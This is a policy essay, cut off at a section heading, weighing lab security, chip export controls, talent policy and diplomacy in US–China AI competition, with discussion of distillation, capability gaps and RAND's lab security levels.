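# Lab security, chip controls, talent or diplomacy: how the United States should divide its effort in AI competition with China

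## The four policies and the disagreement about Chinese progress

The United States and China are the two leading developers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and American companies have so far built the most capable models. The US government wants to keep that lead, partly for commercial reasons and partly because armies and intelligence services can use the same systems. Four kinds of policy affect whether the lead lasts. Lab security means protecting the companies that build the models against hackers, spies and disloyal staff. Export controls are US rules that forbid supplying advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to certain countries and firms, or require a licence to do so. Talent policy covers visas, research funding and other measures that attract able researchers to the United States and keep them there. Diplomacy here means talks with Beijing about limits on AI, common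 safety rules or warnings when something goes wrong. The policy mix is how the government divides money, staff, political capital and attention among the four.

The right mix depends partly on why Chinese labs are so close behind American ones. If they keep up mainly by taking American know-how, better lab security would slow them down. If they would work out the same things for themselves within a few months, better security would delay them by a few months at most, and chips or researchers probably matter more.

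### What goes into a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time. Building one requires computing power, or compute, which comes mostly from specialised chips. It also requires text, code, images and worked examples as data for the model to learn from. Developers also need algorithms, meaning the model's design and the steps used to train it, and people who can choose among designs and notice when a training run is going wrong.

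These inputs are hard to separate. Researchers test an idea by running experiments, often several at increasing scale, and these require chips. Most of the labs' compute spending goes to experiments, according to Anson Ho's essay *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), published by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the industry. A lab short of chips therefore has trouble both testing its ideas and training its models.

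Training a model produces its weights, a file of learned numbers. Anyone who has the file can run the model without knowing how to train one. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, puts the file for a leading model at several terabytes, which makes it difficult but possible to copy out of a company. A thief who did so would skip months of research and the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that training cost. Toner, who leads a centre on technology and security at Georgetown University, ranks weights as the property that labs most need to protect.

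An algorithmic insight is a technique or piece of design know-how that makes AI systems better or cheaper to build. People call it an algorithmic secret until it is published. Similarly, a baker who discovers that dough left overnight needs no kneading can explain the discovery in one sentence, save hours with it, and take it to the next job. According to Toner, algorithmic secrets are often just as short, and researchers frequently carry them in their heads from one company or country to another.

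Distillation is training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Labs routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Distilling a rival's model gives a developer training data that lets it shorten or skip some stages of the work, but cannot reproduce the whole model.

Effective compute is compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. A lab whose methods are four times as efficient as a rival's can do with 25,000 chips what the rival does with 100,000. Chips and know-how can therefore be measured on the same scale, and taking away three quarters of a lab's chips does the same damage as withholding a fourfold improvement in method. This is a simplification, because some insights help more the more chips a lab has. Epoch AI makes this point about the Transformer, the design behind today's language models.

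### How a Chinese lab can advance

The most obvious way for a Chinese lab to advance is through its own research. Chan (2026) gives an example in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, testimony to a House committee. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, devised a form of attention (the step in which a model relates the words of a text to one another) that needs less computation, and Z.ai, another Chinese lab, then adopted it. Labs can also learn from published papers and from open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. They can hire people who have worked at American companies, including Chinese researchers who decide to go home.

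A Chinese lab can also distil an American model to which it has bought access, or obtain an American company's secrets from an insider or an intruder. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage involving confidential files, many of them about the company's AI chips. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal message channels and took details of how the company builds its technology. A thief might also steal a model's weights.

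A Chinese firm can also use American chips by buying them under licence where the rules allow, smuggling them, or renting controlled chips in a data centre abroad, which is known as remote access.

In the table, "strong" means the policy can narrow the route. "Some" means the policy only changes how much a Chinese lab gains from the route, or works only if Beijing cooperates.

| Route | Legal? | Lab security | Export controls | Talent policy | Diplomacy |
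|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own research | Yes | – | Some | Strong | Some |
| Published work and open models | Yes | – | Some | – | – |
| Returning or hired staff | Yes, if they take no secrets | Some | – | Strong | – |
| Distillation | Breach of contract | Strong | Strong, if the rules cover access to models | – | Some |
| Theft of secrets | No | Strong | Some | – | Some |
| Theft of weights | No | Strong | Some | – | Some |
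| American chips | Licensed purchase yes, smuggling no, rental depends on the rules | – | Strong | – | Some |

Three of the seven routes are ordinary science and commerce. Distillation is a borderline case. The American labs forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competing models, so a Chinese lab that does this breaks a contract. Toner thinks that in some cases it might also count as taking trade secrets by improper means.

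Export controls matter for nearly every row in the table because a borrowed idea or a stolen model is of little use without chips to run it on. Talent policy affects Chinese labs' own research because a researcher working in San Francisco is unavailable to a lab in Hangzhou. Diplomacy looks weak in the table partly because its supporters mostly want both countries to handle dangerous systems with care, whoever built them, rather than to block a route.

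Specialists disagree about how much each route contributes to Chinese progress. In *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, McGuire argues that distillation lets a company avoid a significant share of a very expensive training process at effectively no cost. Nathan Lambert takes nearly the opposite view in Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation*. He credits Kimi K3, a large model that the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, to good work on data, algorithms and architecture, and says distillation from American models played a relatively small part at most.

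Toner and Chan take a position between the two. Both take the distillation campaigns seriously and say that Chinese researchers are innovative. Chan attributes the labs' closeness to efficient methods, smuggled chips, computing abroad and distillation, but does not estimate how much each contributes. Toner says that public information is not enough to determine how much distillation contributes.

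### How far behind Chinese models are

The capability gap is how long the best Chinese models trail the best American ones on a stated measure. Its size varies noticeably depending on the measure.

Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, into a single capabilities index. On that index, Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026) gives a shorter lag, using an index from the firm Artificial Analysis. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that an American model had reached 93 days earlier. (Raschka compared open-weight models with closed ones, but the figure also works for China because the leading open-weight model is Chinese. An even better closed Chinese model would make the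 gap smaller.) The lag was longer on hacking and other cyber tasks. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) compared Z.ai's GLM-5.3 in October 2026 with the record of closed models and found a lag of six to seven months.

Much of the spread comes from the choice of test. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined DeepSeek V4 Pro in spring 2026. The model looked about two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report, but CAISI (2026) found it about eight months behind on its own set, which includes unpublished tasks. Unpublished tasks matter because a developer can tune a model to public ones, on purpose or by accident. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison across 17 benchmarks, found the same pattern, with a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones.

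Indices also weight skills differently. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), placed Kimi K3 about one and a half months behind on Artificial Analysis's main index, which leans towards office-type agent work and short coding problems. The same model was about five months behind on Epoch's index. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reports that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute concluded from Kimi K3's performance that China had caught up. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the five-month gap on Epoch's index.

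Chinese models are not always weakest in cyber. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released in June, matched an American model from December on overall ability but a more recent one, from February, on cyber. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), puts the cyber lag at four to seven months for recent open models, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

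The measured lag also depends on the date of measurement. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on November 4. A month later it was 93 days behind, although neither side's relevant model had changed, because the lag grows by a day every day until the next release. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* describes earlier examples. Open models did not pass GPT-3.5 Turbo until July 2024, by which time OpenAI had released GPT-4o, but DeepSeek V3 nearly matched GPT-4o that December. Averages over different periods differ for a similar reason. Epoch AI put the average lag of open-weight models at four months between January and May 2026, while the same index gives seven months for Chinese models over the longer run.

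All these figures measure how long ago the leader stood where the follower stands now. scaling01 also estimated how long the follower would take to match the leader's newest advance. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview on April 7, and the analyst, projecting from the trends in July 2026, expected Moonshot and Z.ai to reach its level in late December, between eight and nine months after the announcement. When the leader is speeding up, this forward-looking gap is longer than the backward-looking one. Comparisons of public models can also miss part of the American lead, since Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview six weeks before the announcement, though Chinese labs may hold models back as well.

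A reasonable range for the American lead in general ability at the end of 2026 is four to eight months, giving more weight to tests that developers cannot see in advance. The three-month figure is closer to what a customer choosing between products would notice. Either way, the lead is short enough that a policy that delays Chinese labs or speeds up American ones by two months changes it appreciably.

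### Why the policies compete with one another

The United States cannot pursue all four policies at full strength, because they draw on the same limited resources and can get in each other's way. Tracing a smuggled shipment and investigating a break-in at a lab both take trained investigators, and the government has a limited number of them. Political capital is limited as well. A company that has just accepted expensive security rules is likely to fight harder against losing foreign customers, and Congress has time for only a few technology bills.

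Security can also slow the labs it protects. Researchers work faster when they can read one another's results, and isolating teams prevents this. Strict screening of foreign-born staff may stop a spy, but it will probably also deter some excellent recruits, so it conflicts with talent policy. Toner warns that many measures against distillation would also flag legitimate customers, and that focusing narrowly on distillation could draw effort away from other threats.

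Bargaining room is the least visible of the scarce resources. Washington cannot offer chips as a concession if it has sworn never to sell them, and it cannot easily get them back once it has sold them. In Chan's assessment, chip controls have held back Chinese labs in the near term but have also pushed Beijing to build its own chip industry.

The four policies are best compared by what one more official or another million dollars would achieve in each. A lab with poor security gains more from its first security team than from its tenth, so the most important policy may not be the one where extra effort does the most good.

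Four positions dominate the debate over how the United States should divide its effort. One group would secure the labs first, arguing that an advantage is worth little while a rival can steal it. A second would start by controlling chips and access to models, because it thinks access to compute determines who can train and run the best systems, wherever the ideas come from. Advocates of talent policy reply that the ideas come from people, many of them born in China, and that America gains most by remaining the place where they want to work. A fourth group favours negotiation, arguing that some dangers from AI cross borders, so the United States needs an understanding with Beijing however large its lead.

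Few participants fit just one position. Chan, for example, would keep export controls and open safety channels with China, but would put most of the American effort into strengthening AI at home through electricity for data centres, open models, and compute for university researchers.

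## The case for securing the labs first

Advocates of securing the labs first argue that if American results reach China within weeks, the money the United States spends on getting ahead also advances Chinese research. A rival can copy methods and model weights cheaply, and the company that developed them may never notice.

### Aschenbrenner's argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for securing the labs first in June 2024, in "Lock Down the Labs," an essay in his series Situational Awareness. He thought American companies might build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the intellectual work people do, by about 2027, and that its successors would decide military competition. In his view, a lead of one or two years would leave time to make such systems safe, while a lead of only one or two months would force both the United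 States and China to rush.

The argument begins with the pace at which algorithms improve. On Aschenbrenner's figures, better methods cut the compute needed for a given result roughly threefold each year. A Chinese lab two years behind in its methods would therefore need about ten times as much compute to match an American one, and a lab four years behind would need about a hundred times as much. Aschenbrenner expected American labs to be years ahead if they kept their secrets, and so put the value of those secrets at a computing cluster 10 to 100 times larger. (The range is open to dispute, partly because a lab needs chips to exploit a secret.)

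Aschenbrenner guessed that export controls raised Chinese labs' compute costs about threefold, and one year's worth of leaked methods would cancel that. The essay still supports the controls, and they and lab security reinforce each other. A lab that pays three times as much for compute and, without the leaked methods, needs ten times as much of it pays thirty times as much in total.

Some secrets might matter more than these multiples suggest. In 2024 the labs were running short of good text to train on, and Aschenbrenner doubted that more compute alone could produce much better models. The labs were working on ways round this, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error on tasks that a computer can score. Without those methods, a country would be unable to make much better models, however many chips it had.

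This also explains why Aschenbrenner wanted to protect secrets years before weights. GPT-4's weights, if stolen in 2024, would soon have been out of date. An AGI's weights would be very valuable, but nobody had trained an AGI yet. The methods for building one, however, were already taking shape in the labs' code and conversations, and a leak could not be undone. Work on weight security also had to start early, because secure data centres take years to design and build.

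Aschenbrenner grants that strict security slows research, but thinks a 10% slowdown is worth accepting because an advantage that grows at 90% of full speed is better than one that leaks away entirely. How worthwhile this is depends on how much Chinese labs rely on American ideas. With a 10% slowdown, American labs make 1.2 months less progress each year. If Chinese labs mostly follow American ideas, they slow down too, and the lead survives. If they make the same discoveries independently, they gain 1.2 months a year and close a six-month gap in five years.

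The essay's historical precedent comes from the race for the atomic bomb. In 1940 Leo Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements showing that graphite would work in a reactor. The next year a German physicist, Walther Bothe, measured graphite wrongly and rejected it. The German project turned to heavy water, a choice that Aschenbrenner thinks doomed it. The Germans could have caught the error if Fermi had published his figures. This is a good example of what one small secret can do, but it depended on luck, since Fermi's silence would have gained little if Bothe had measured correctly.

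### What later years have borne out

Reinforcement learning became a main source of progress, as Aschenbrenner expected, and his timetable has held up better than many readers thought it would. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a public list of safety and security goals, Anthropic considers it plausible that its systems could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027.

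Aschenbrenner's essay predicted that American labs would lead by several years unless their secrets leaked. That lead has not appeared. OpenAI showed its first reasoning model, trained with reinforcement learning, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released a comparable one, R1, in January 2025. Chinese models now trail by four to eight months. This short gap is consistent with leaks, but also with Chinese researchers having worked out the methods themselves, so the gap alone cannot show who is right.

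The essay also predicted that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months, a period that ended in June 2026. Few thefts have been proven, and outsiders cannot tell how many others went unnoticed.

### Unreleased models and weak incentives

Other advocates worry more about finished models than about methods. Covino and Delaney argue in *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* that the most valuable targets are models that companies use internally and have not released. A thief could use such a model for hacking or weapons research. Chinese developers could also distil it into smaller models that run on fewer chips, which would weaken the export controls. Covino and Delaney add that Chinese hackers might come to know more about the best American models than American officials do.

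Events since then have strengthened their premise. In August 2026 Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2", which its staff use heavily for coding and other internal work, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Zvi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model can substitute for the company's researchers, against 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. Zvi points out that Model 2 may just be specialised for internal tasks, but a thief interested in AI research would want it for that reason.

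The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, makes the most political version of the case in *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* (Mahmood 2026). The paper treats distillation, espionage and possible sabotage as parts of one campaign that the Chinese state supports. Its argument about incentives is the useful part for deciding how to divide American effort. When a Chinese agency steals from an American lab, much of the harm is to national security and little of it appears in the company's accounts, so the company spends too little on prevention.

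Mahmood wants Congress to direct the Pentagon to set minimum security standards for every American AI developer. A 2026 defence law already calls for a framework of standards, but it covers only military contractors and sets no deadline for putting them into practice. Mahmood also wants legal protection for employees who report weaknesses, citing press accounts of companies discouraging security staff from speaking to policymakers. Another proposal is an official intelligence estimate of how much China gains from each kind of theft. It would be cheap and would help settle the disagreement that the choice among the four policies depends on.

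Mahmood's account of lab security is partly out of date. To show how exposed the labs are, Mahmood quotes Aschenbrenner's 2024 description of companies with almost no background checks or internal barriers. The labs have tightened security since then, but not enough to stop a determined state.

### What the policy would involve

"Secure the labs" can mean anything from better passwords to a guarded compound. RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, has produced the most detailed scale of lab security. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends an earlier RAND scale for protecting model weights to cover know-how.

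The researchers drew on 20 experts and a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, which ten of the experts attended in person. Participants rated how feasible each route of attack was for weak and strong attackers, and how well various defences would work. The researchers compared the two sets of ratings to find where a proposed security level was too lax or too strict, then adjusted the levels. They also interviewed eight experts. Nearly all the participants were security specialists and only one had expertise in AI research, so the results are better evidence of which defences would stop a spy than of how much those defences would hamper research.

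Insights are harder to guard than weights, mainly because they are in so many places. A company can keep its weights on a few servers and forbid anyone to put them on a laptop, but a new training method exists in code, documents, slides, messages and the memories of the people who worked on it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong relation between an insight's value and how easy it is to defend. The Transformer, for example, was among the most valuable ideas in the field, and its central mechanism takes little time to explain.

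The experts worried most about people, including employees who accidentally reveal something at a conference or a party. They also judged that even amateurs could use several routes of attack, because these rely on the defender's mistakes.

A lab cannot lock its insights in one place, so it has to limit how many people and machines hold all of them. Security specialists call this compartmentalisation, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues organise their scale around it. At level 2, the lab informally shares sensitive work only with the teams that need it. Level 3 adds formal compartments, with lists of who may enter each one. At level 4, computer systems enforce the boundaries, so a spy who gets hired can reach only one area of research. At level 5, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments.

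Each level corresponds to an attacker of a certain strength.

| Level | Attacker | Typical measures | Effect on research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with a few days and up to $1,000 | Multi-factor login, encrypted disks, intrusion detection | Minimal |
| 2 | One professional with several weeks and up to $10,000 | Staff training, exit procedures, need-to-know sharing | Minimal |
| 3 | Ten professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or a disloyal employee | Formal compartments, monitoring for insider threats, no personal devices for research | Noticeable |
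| 4 | A state's ordinary operation, with 100 people, a year and up to $10 million | Networks cut off from the internet, shielded rooms, strict travel rules | Changes how the company works |
| 5 | A state's top-priority operation, with 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion | Isolated sites, security clearances, separate suppliers for each compartment | Security comes before convenience and working systems |

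Companies can reach the first three levels by themselves. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think many developers already meet levels 1 and 2, and compare level 3 to what security-conscious defence contractors do. Levels 4 and 5 may require government help, for instance to vet staff, and some of the preparation takes years. The step from level 3 to level 4 matters a great deal for competition with China because the most capable states can mount a level-4 operation more than 100 times a year, so a lab at level 3 is exposed even to a state that takes only a routine interest in it.

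Level 4 would considerably change how researchers work. Those working on protected insights could work remotely only from an approved fixed location, and would have to report certain relationships and get the company's approval to publish. Screeners would check staff as they left secure areas. Those areas would have no wireless internet, and researchers could use AI coding assistants only if the models ran on local machines. A lab that builds such assistants can host its own, so this rule would hurt it less than most companies. Staff would also have to take holidays, because irregularities tend to surface when somebody else takes over a job.

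Level 5 rules out remote work on the protected insights and may involve living on site. The ban on working in two top compartments could be the most damaging rule, because AI researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas. A company would have to organise its projects so that few people needed to combine ideas from different compartments.

The experts mostly agreed that the threat was real and that strong security would be expensive, but they disagreed on whether the benefit justified the cost for a particular company. Some cybersecurity specialists also doubted the value of shielded rooms and soundproofing, which most people with an intelligence background considered essential.

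Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave it to others to decide which insights deserve which level, but they note that some insights stay valuable for weeks and others for years. Moving a whole company into a compound would make little sense if it only protected a technique that rivals will find within a month. The most defensible policy is probably level 3 for nearly everything and level 4 for a small number of long-lived insights and the strongest unreleased models.

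### How secure the leading labs are now

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay on internal models, puts the leading companies at roughly level 3 on RAND's scale for securing model weights. Protecting insights requires further measures, so a lab at level 3 for weights may well be at level 2 for insights. Even so, security has clearly improved since 2024, when Google DeepMind, by Aschenbrenner's account, placed itself at the lowest of the five levels on its own scale.

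Outsiders have to trust much of what the companies say about their security. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the companies' safety frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds and genuinely independent audits. OpenAI's framework promises extra security for some internal models during development, but *Closing the AI Security Gap* found the details vague or missing.

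Anthropic publishes more about its plans than most labs. Its policy once described a future security standard that would protect model weights against states. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, an earlier critique of the labs' plans, doubted that the company was on track to meet that standard. The standard in force at the time was much narrower, and in May 2025 Anthropic amended it to exclude sophisticated insiders and insiders compromised by a state from the threats it covered.

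Anthropic has since changed what it promises. The July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends security roughly in line with RAND's level 4 for any developer whose AI can automate research, but Anthropic does not commit to meeting that standard alone. Its own plan for that stage is ambitious security research, close monitoring of its internal work and several safety measures. It aims to complete its broadest security upgrade by July 2027, some months after the earliest date it thinks its AI might automate research.

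Recent incidents have mostly involved carelessness and outside suppliers. In spring 2026 Anthropic exposed information about Mythos Preview through a misconfigured publishing system, and then accidentally released its coding tool's source code. In April an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach the model, as *Closing the AI Security Gap* recounts. Ofonagoro (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor*, reported that incidents at three companies that summer involved one outside testing firm, so a weakness at a single supplier can affect several labs.

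Contractors are a particular problem. About 50,000 outside workers had access to Anthropic models with the biological-weapons filters switched off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Their employers had vetted them, often poorly, and Anthropic concedes that before April 2026 a hostile person could probably have got such a job. These workers were chatting with the models and had no access to the weights or the research code, but the episode shows how loosely a leading lab screened outside workers.

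Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents, a scale that points to control problems at the companies. The number is a poor measure of spying, because a company that monitors its systems more closely will find more incidents. None of these cases proves that China took anything, but they suggest that the labs still have weaknesses that are fairly cheap to fix, which is a reason to spend the next dollar on security.

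### Cost, feasibility and the role of government

Critics of tight security mostly worry that it would slow American labs enough to lose the lead that security was supposed to protect. Nobody has good public data on the size of the slowdown, and Aschenbrenner's 10% figure is illustrative. Anthropic has built small test environments partly to measure how much extreme security reduces productivity, but it has not given a figure in its public updates.

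Advocates reply that the burden depends on how much of the company the rules cover. *Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes "differential security", where a company applies stricter rules to its riskiest internal models first and learns from the experience. Aschenbrenner adds that tightening security gradually would disrupt research less than a sudden crackdown in a crisis. Poor security can also slow a lab down. Anthropic paused some higher-risk training on unreleased models for several weeks after its incidents in summer 2026, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

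It is also unclear whether labs can reach the higher levels in time. In May 2026 Anthropic wrote that, after early discussions, it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years, which is when it thinks powerful AI may arrive. By October it had built prototypes of isolated working environments and planned to run some models in isolation soon. The original plan, which the company lists on its *Previous goals* page, also included physical security, and most of that work gave way to other priorities. The October update makes level 4 seem closer than it did in May, but it covers prototypes, not a whole company working in isolated environments.

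Aschenbrenner answers the objection that securing the labs is futile by pointing to trading firms, whose staff could give away a profitable strategy in an hour's conversation but mostly keep it secret. He says only a few dozen people at a lab need the full details of a given breakthrough. The comparison works for ordinary commercial espionage but less well for an intelligence service prepared to spend years on one target, and Aschenbrenner does not claim otherwise.

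But security only has to stay ahead of the effort China actually makes, and Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that Beijing had not yet taken AGI seriously enough to make its greatest effort. Lohn (2026), in testimony to a congressional commission on China, still saw the two countries as pursuing different goals, with American companies seeking the most capable systems regardless of cost. If that is right, level 3 with some of level 4 would stop much of what China attempts. It would stop much less if Beijing decided to try harder, and the slowest measures would then take years to put in place.

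The main limit on the case for security is that Chinese labs can make the same discoveries without stealing them. Security lengthens the leak time, which is how long after an American discovery a Chinese lab would obtain it by theft, hiring or gossip. It does not change the rediscovery time, which is how long the Chinese lab would need to find the same thing on its own or from public work. Suppose an insight leaks after three months and a Chinese lab would rediscover it after eight. Perfect secrecy would then delay the lab by five months, and further spending would add nothing. If rediscovery takes only four months, the delay is one month, which would hardly justify the harm a stricter regime would do to research and to the recruitment of foreign-born staff.

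Even when tighter security would benefit the country overall, a company acting alone may be right to refuse it. A lab that accepts a 10% slowdown falls behind its American competitors, and the country gains little, because Chinese intelligence can look for similar know-how at whichever lab is least careful. In what Aschenbrenner calls a tragedy of the commons, all the labs might prefer that everyone accept the slowdown, but none wants to go first.

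Anthropic's policy change is an example of the problem. Its earlier policy committed it to pause development if it could not put the required protections in place in time. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company now thinks some of those commitments make sense only if other companies match them, since it might otherwise fall behind. A sceptic could call this an excuse for a weaker promise, but it is also what the theory predicts of a company that takes the threat seriously and has competitors. A rule binding on every lab would remove both the risk of falling behind and the excuse.

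Companies have commercial reasons to hide their methods from one another, and these are probably enough to get them to level 2 or 3. Government adds the most beyond that level, because it can make all the labs bear the same cost and provide what they cannot buy, such as intelligence about attackers and the legal power to vet staff thoroughly. Aschenbrenner cites a security expert who thought that even after an all-out private effort, China could probably still steal an AGI's weights if it made this its top priority. The expert thought only something close to a government project would bring the chance below 10%.

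The US government's own security record is a fair objection to relying on it to secure the labs. Hackers once stole 22 million security-clearance files from it, a theft Aschenbrenner himself lists as an example of what foreign spies have done. He answers that no other body has the experience or authority to protect secrets at this level.

The advocates differ on how far the government should go. Covino and Delaney would begin with threat briefings, voluntary guidelines and a lead agency for the industry. Mahmood wants binding minimum standards. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach the top of RAND's scale. Binding rules would need inspectors and penalties. RAND researchers studied compliance in the nuclear, chemical and health-care industries and described three possible models, one of which is government enforcement for high-risk developers.

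Federal policy is still closer to voluntary than mandatory. Executive Order 14409 sets up classified assessments of AI models' cyber capabilities and lets the government choose "trusted partners" for early access to new models, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. The assessments show officials which models most need protection, but they do not require developers to protect them.

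## The case for restricting chips and model access first

Lab security protects what American companies know. Supporters of export controls think Chinese labs already know enough, or soon will, and that a shortage of chips is what holds them back. They would have the United States put most of its effort into denying those labs advanced chips and the models trained on them.

### Anthropic's two scenarios

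Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, sets out this view at length. The company has a commercial interest in the view because it competes with cheaper Chinese models, could lose business when a rival distils Anthropic's models, and needs many advanced chips itself. The paper's figures therefore need checking against those from other sources.

Anthropic says Chinese labs have world-class researchers, cheap energy and plenty of data, but too few chips and too little money to buy them. Chinese factories cannot make up the shortage. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. That percentage can fall even while Huawei's output grows, because Nvidia's output is growing faster.

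Anthropic thinks Chinese models are only months behind American ones because Chinese labs get around the chip controls in two ways. They use American chips that they smuggle in or rent abroad, and they use American models. The labs open thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect model outputs for distillation, and they also use the models as tools in their own research. It makes sense to treat chips and models together because distillation gives a lab some of the benefit of American compute without the chips. Distillation also takes compute, so a lab with fewer chips could do less of it.

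Anthropic thinks the United States and its allies might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they cut off Chinese labs' access to advanced chips and American models. In its first scenario for 2028, they have done this, and no Chinese lab matches that year's best American models until 2029 or 2030. In the second, access stays open and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Beijing compensates for that gap by adopting AI faster in its army and economy, and by selling cheap models and older Chinese chips to the rest of the world. Anthropic also fears that a close race would push companies in both countries to release models without proper safety tests.

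Anthropic wants larger budgets for enforcing chip controls, an end to remote access to chips, and tighter control of chipmaking equipment and its maintenance. It also wants Congress to make clear that this kind of model distillation is illegal, and it wants American labs to be able to share evidence with one another and with the government. By May a House committee had unanimously approved a bill on distillation.

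### Why the argument survives Chinese innovation

Unlike lab security, export controls slow even a lab that makes all its own discoveries, because the lab still needs chips to test its methods, train its models and serve customers. Anyone unsure how much China depends on American know-how therefore has a reason to favour chip controls.

Effective compute gives a rough sense of how much the controls slow a Chinese lab. If American labs' compute grows fourfold a year and their methods become three times as efficient, which is Aschenbrenner's figure, their effective compute, the product of the two, grows twelvefold a year. One study that Anthropic cites estimates that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if it tightened the controls. A Chinese lab with equally good methods and an eleventh of the compute would be about where its American rival was a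 year earlier (log 11 ÷ log 12 ≈ 0.96 years). With a third of the compute, it would be a little over five months behind.

The fourfold growth rate is only an illustration, and measured ability does not follow effective compute exactly. Still, the calculation suggests that the lower end of Anthropic's range is realistic even if Chinese labs match every American idea. The upper end, a 24-month lead, is harder to reach. It would require a 144-fold advantage in effective compute, so American methods would also have to be about 13 times as efficient as Chinese ones.

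Anthropic responds that a lead in chips produces a lead in methods, because experiments take compute, and that this happens faster as models do more of the research. If that is right, a compute lead grows by itself. But a 13-fold difference in efficiency is very large, and it would not last if the methods leaked. A two-year lead therefore requires good lab security as well as chip controls.

### How large the compute gap is

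Anthropic's figure for Huawei agrees with later work at Epoch AI. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) multiplied each chip's performance by the number produced and found that Huawei makes roughly one twenty-fifth as much total compute as Nvidia. Huawei plans to put more computing power in each chip, connect far more chips into a single system and improve its software. Somala and Bye expect substantial progress by 2030 but think Huawei is unlikely to catch up, because export controls restrict the most important ways it could expand.

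Comparing Huawei with Nvidia doesn't fully measure the American advantage over China. American labs also use chips designed by Google and Amazon, which increases the advantage, while Chinese companies own and rent many American chips, which reduces it.

*Securing the AGI Laurel*, by Barath Harithas of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, forecast that by the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI accelerators (chips specialised for AI) and China 4.6 million. About 2.7 million of China's chips would be ones that American companies had modified to comply with the export rules, and 1.9 million would come from Huawei, so China would depend on American designs for well over half its stock. The count overstates China's relative computing power by treating weak and strong chips alike, but understates it by leaving out smuggled chips and chips rented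 abroad.

Harithas thinks national chip totals matter less than how many chips China can gather for one lab. When he wrote, the largest American training runs used about 100,000 chips, roughly 2% of the stock he forecast for China. A run with 500,000 would take only 11% of it. A government willing to leave other users short of chips could therefore keep one lab near the frontier, even if China had far fewer chips overall than the United States.

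CSIS expects that if current trends continue, a single frontier model will need millions of chips by 2030, and a mixture of smuggled, modified and domestic chips will no longer be enough. On this view, the controls have most of their effect later, so they are less useful to someone who expects the decisive advances in 2027.

Recent evidence suggests that China has not yet concentrated its own chips on a scale close to America's. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images and public documents to study a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia that is one of China's largest AI data centres. Cottier and Bye estimate that it has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, and expect it to stay far behind until at least 2028. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei's chips are fewer, weaker and less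 efficient than Nvidia's.

Satellites could miss some Chinese compute. Harithas expects Beijing to hide large clusters, perhaps at aluminium smelters, where heavy electricity use would look normal. He also mentions reports that Chinese developers already train models across several data centres at once. A more important gap in the evidence is that a Chinese lab's largest cluster may be in another country. Until November 2026 a Chinese company could legally rent chips in Malaysia that it could not have bought for use in Shanghai, so Horinger probably understates how much compute the best Chinese labs had for training.

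### How the controls developed

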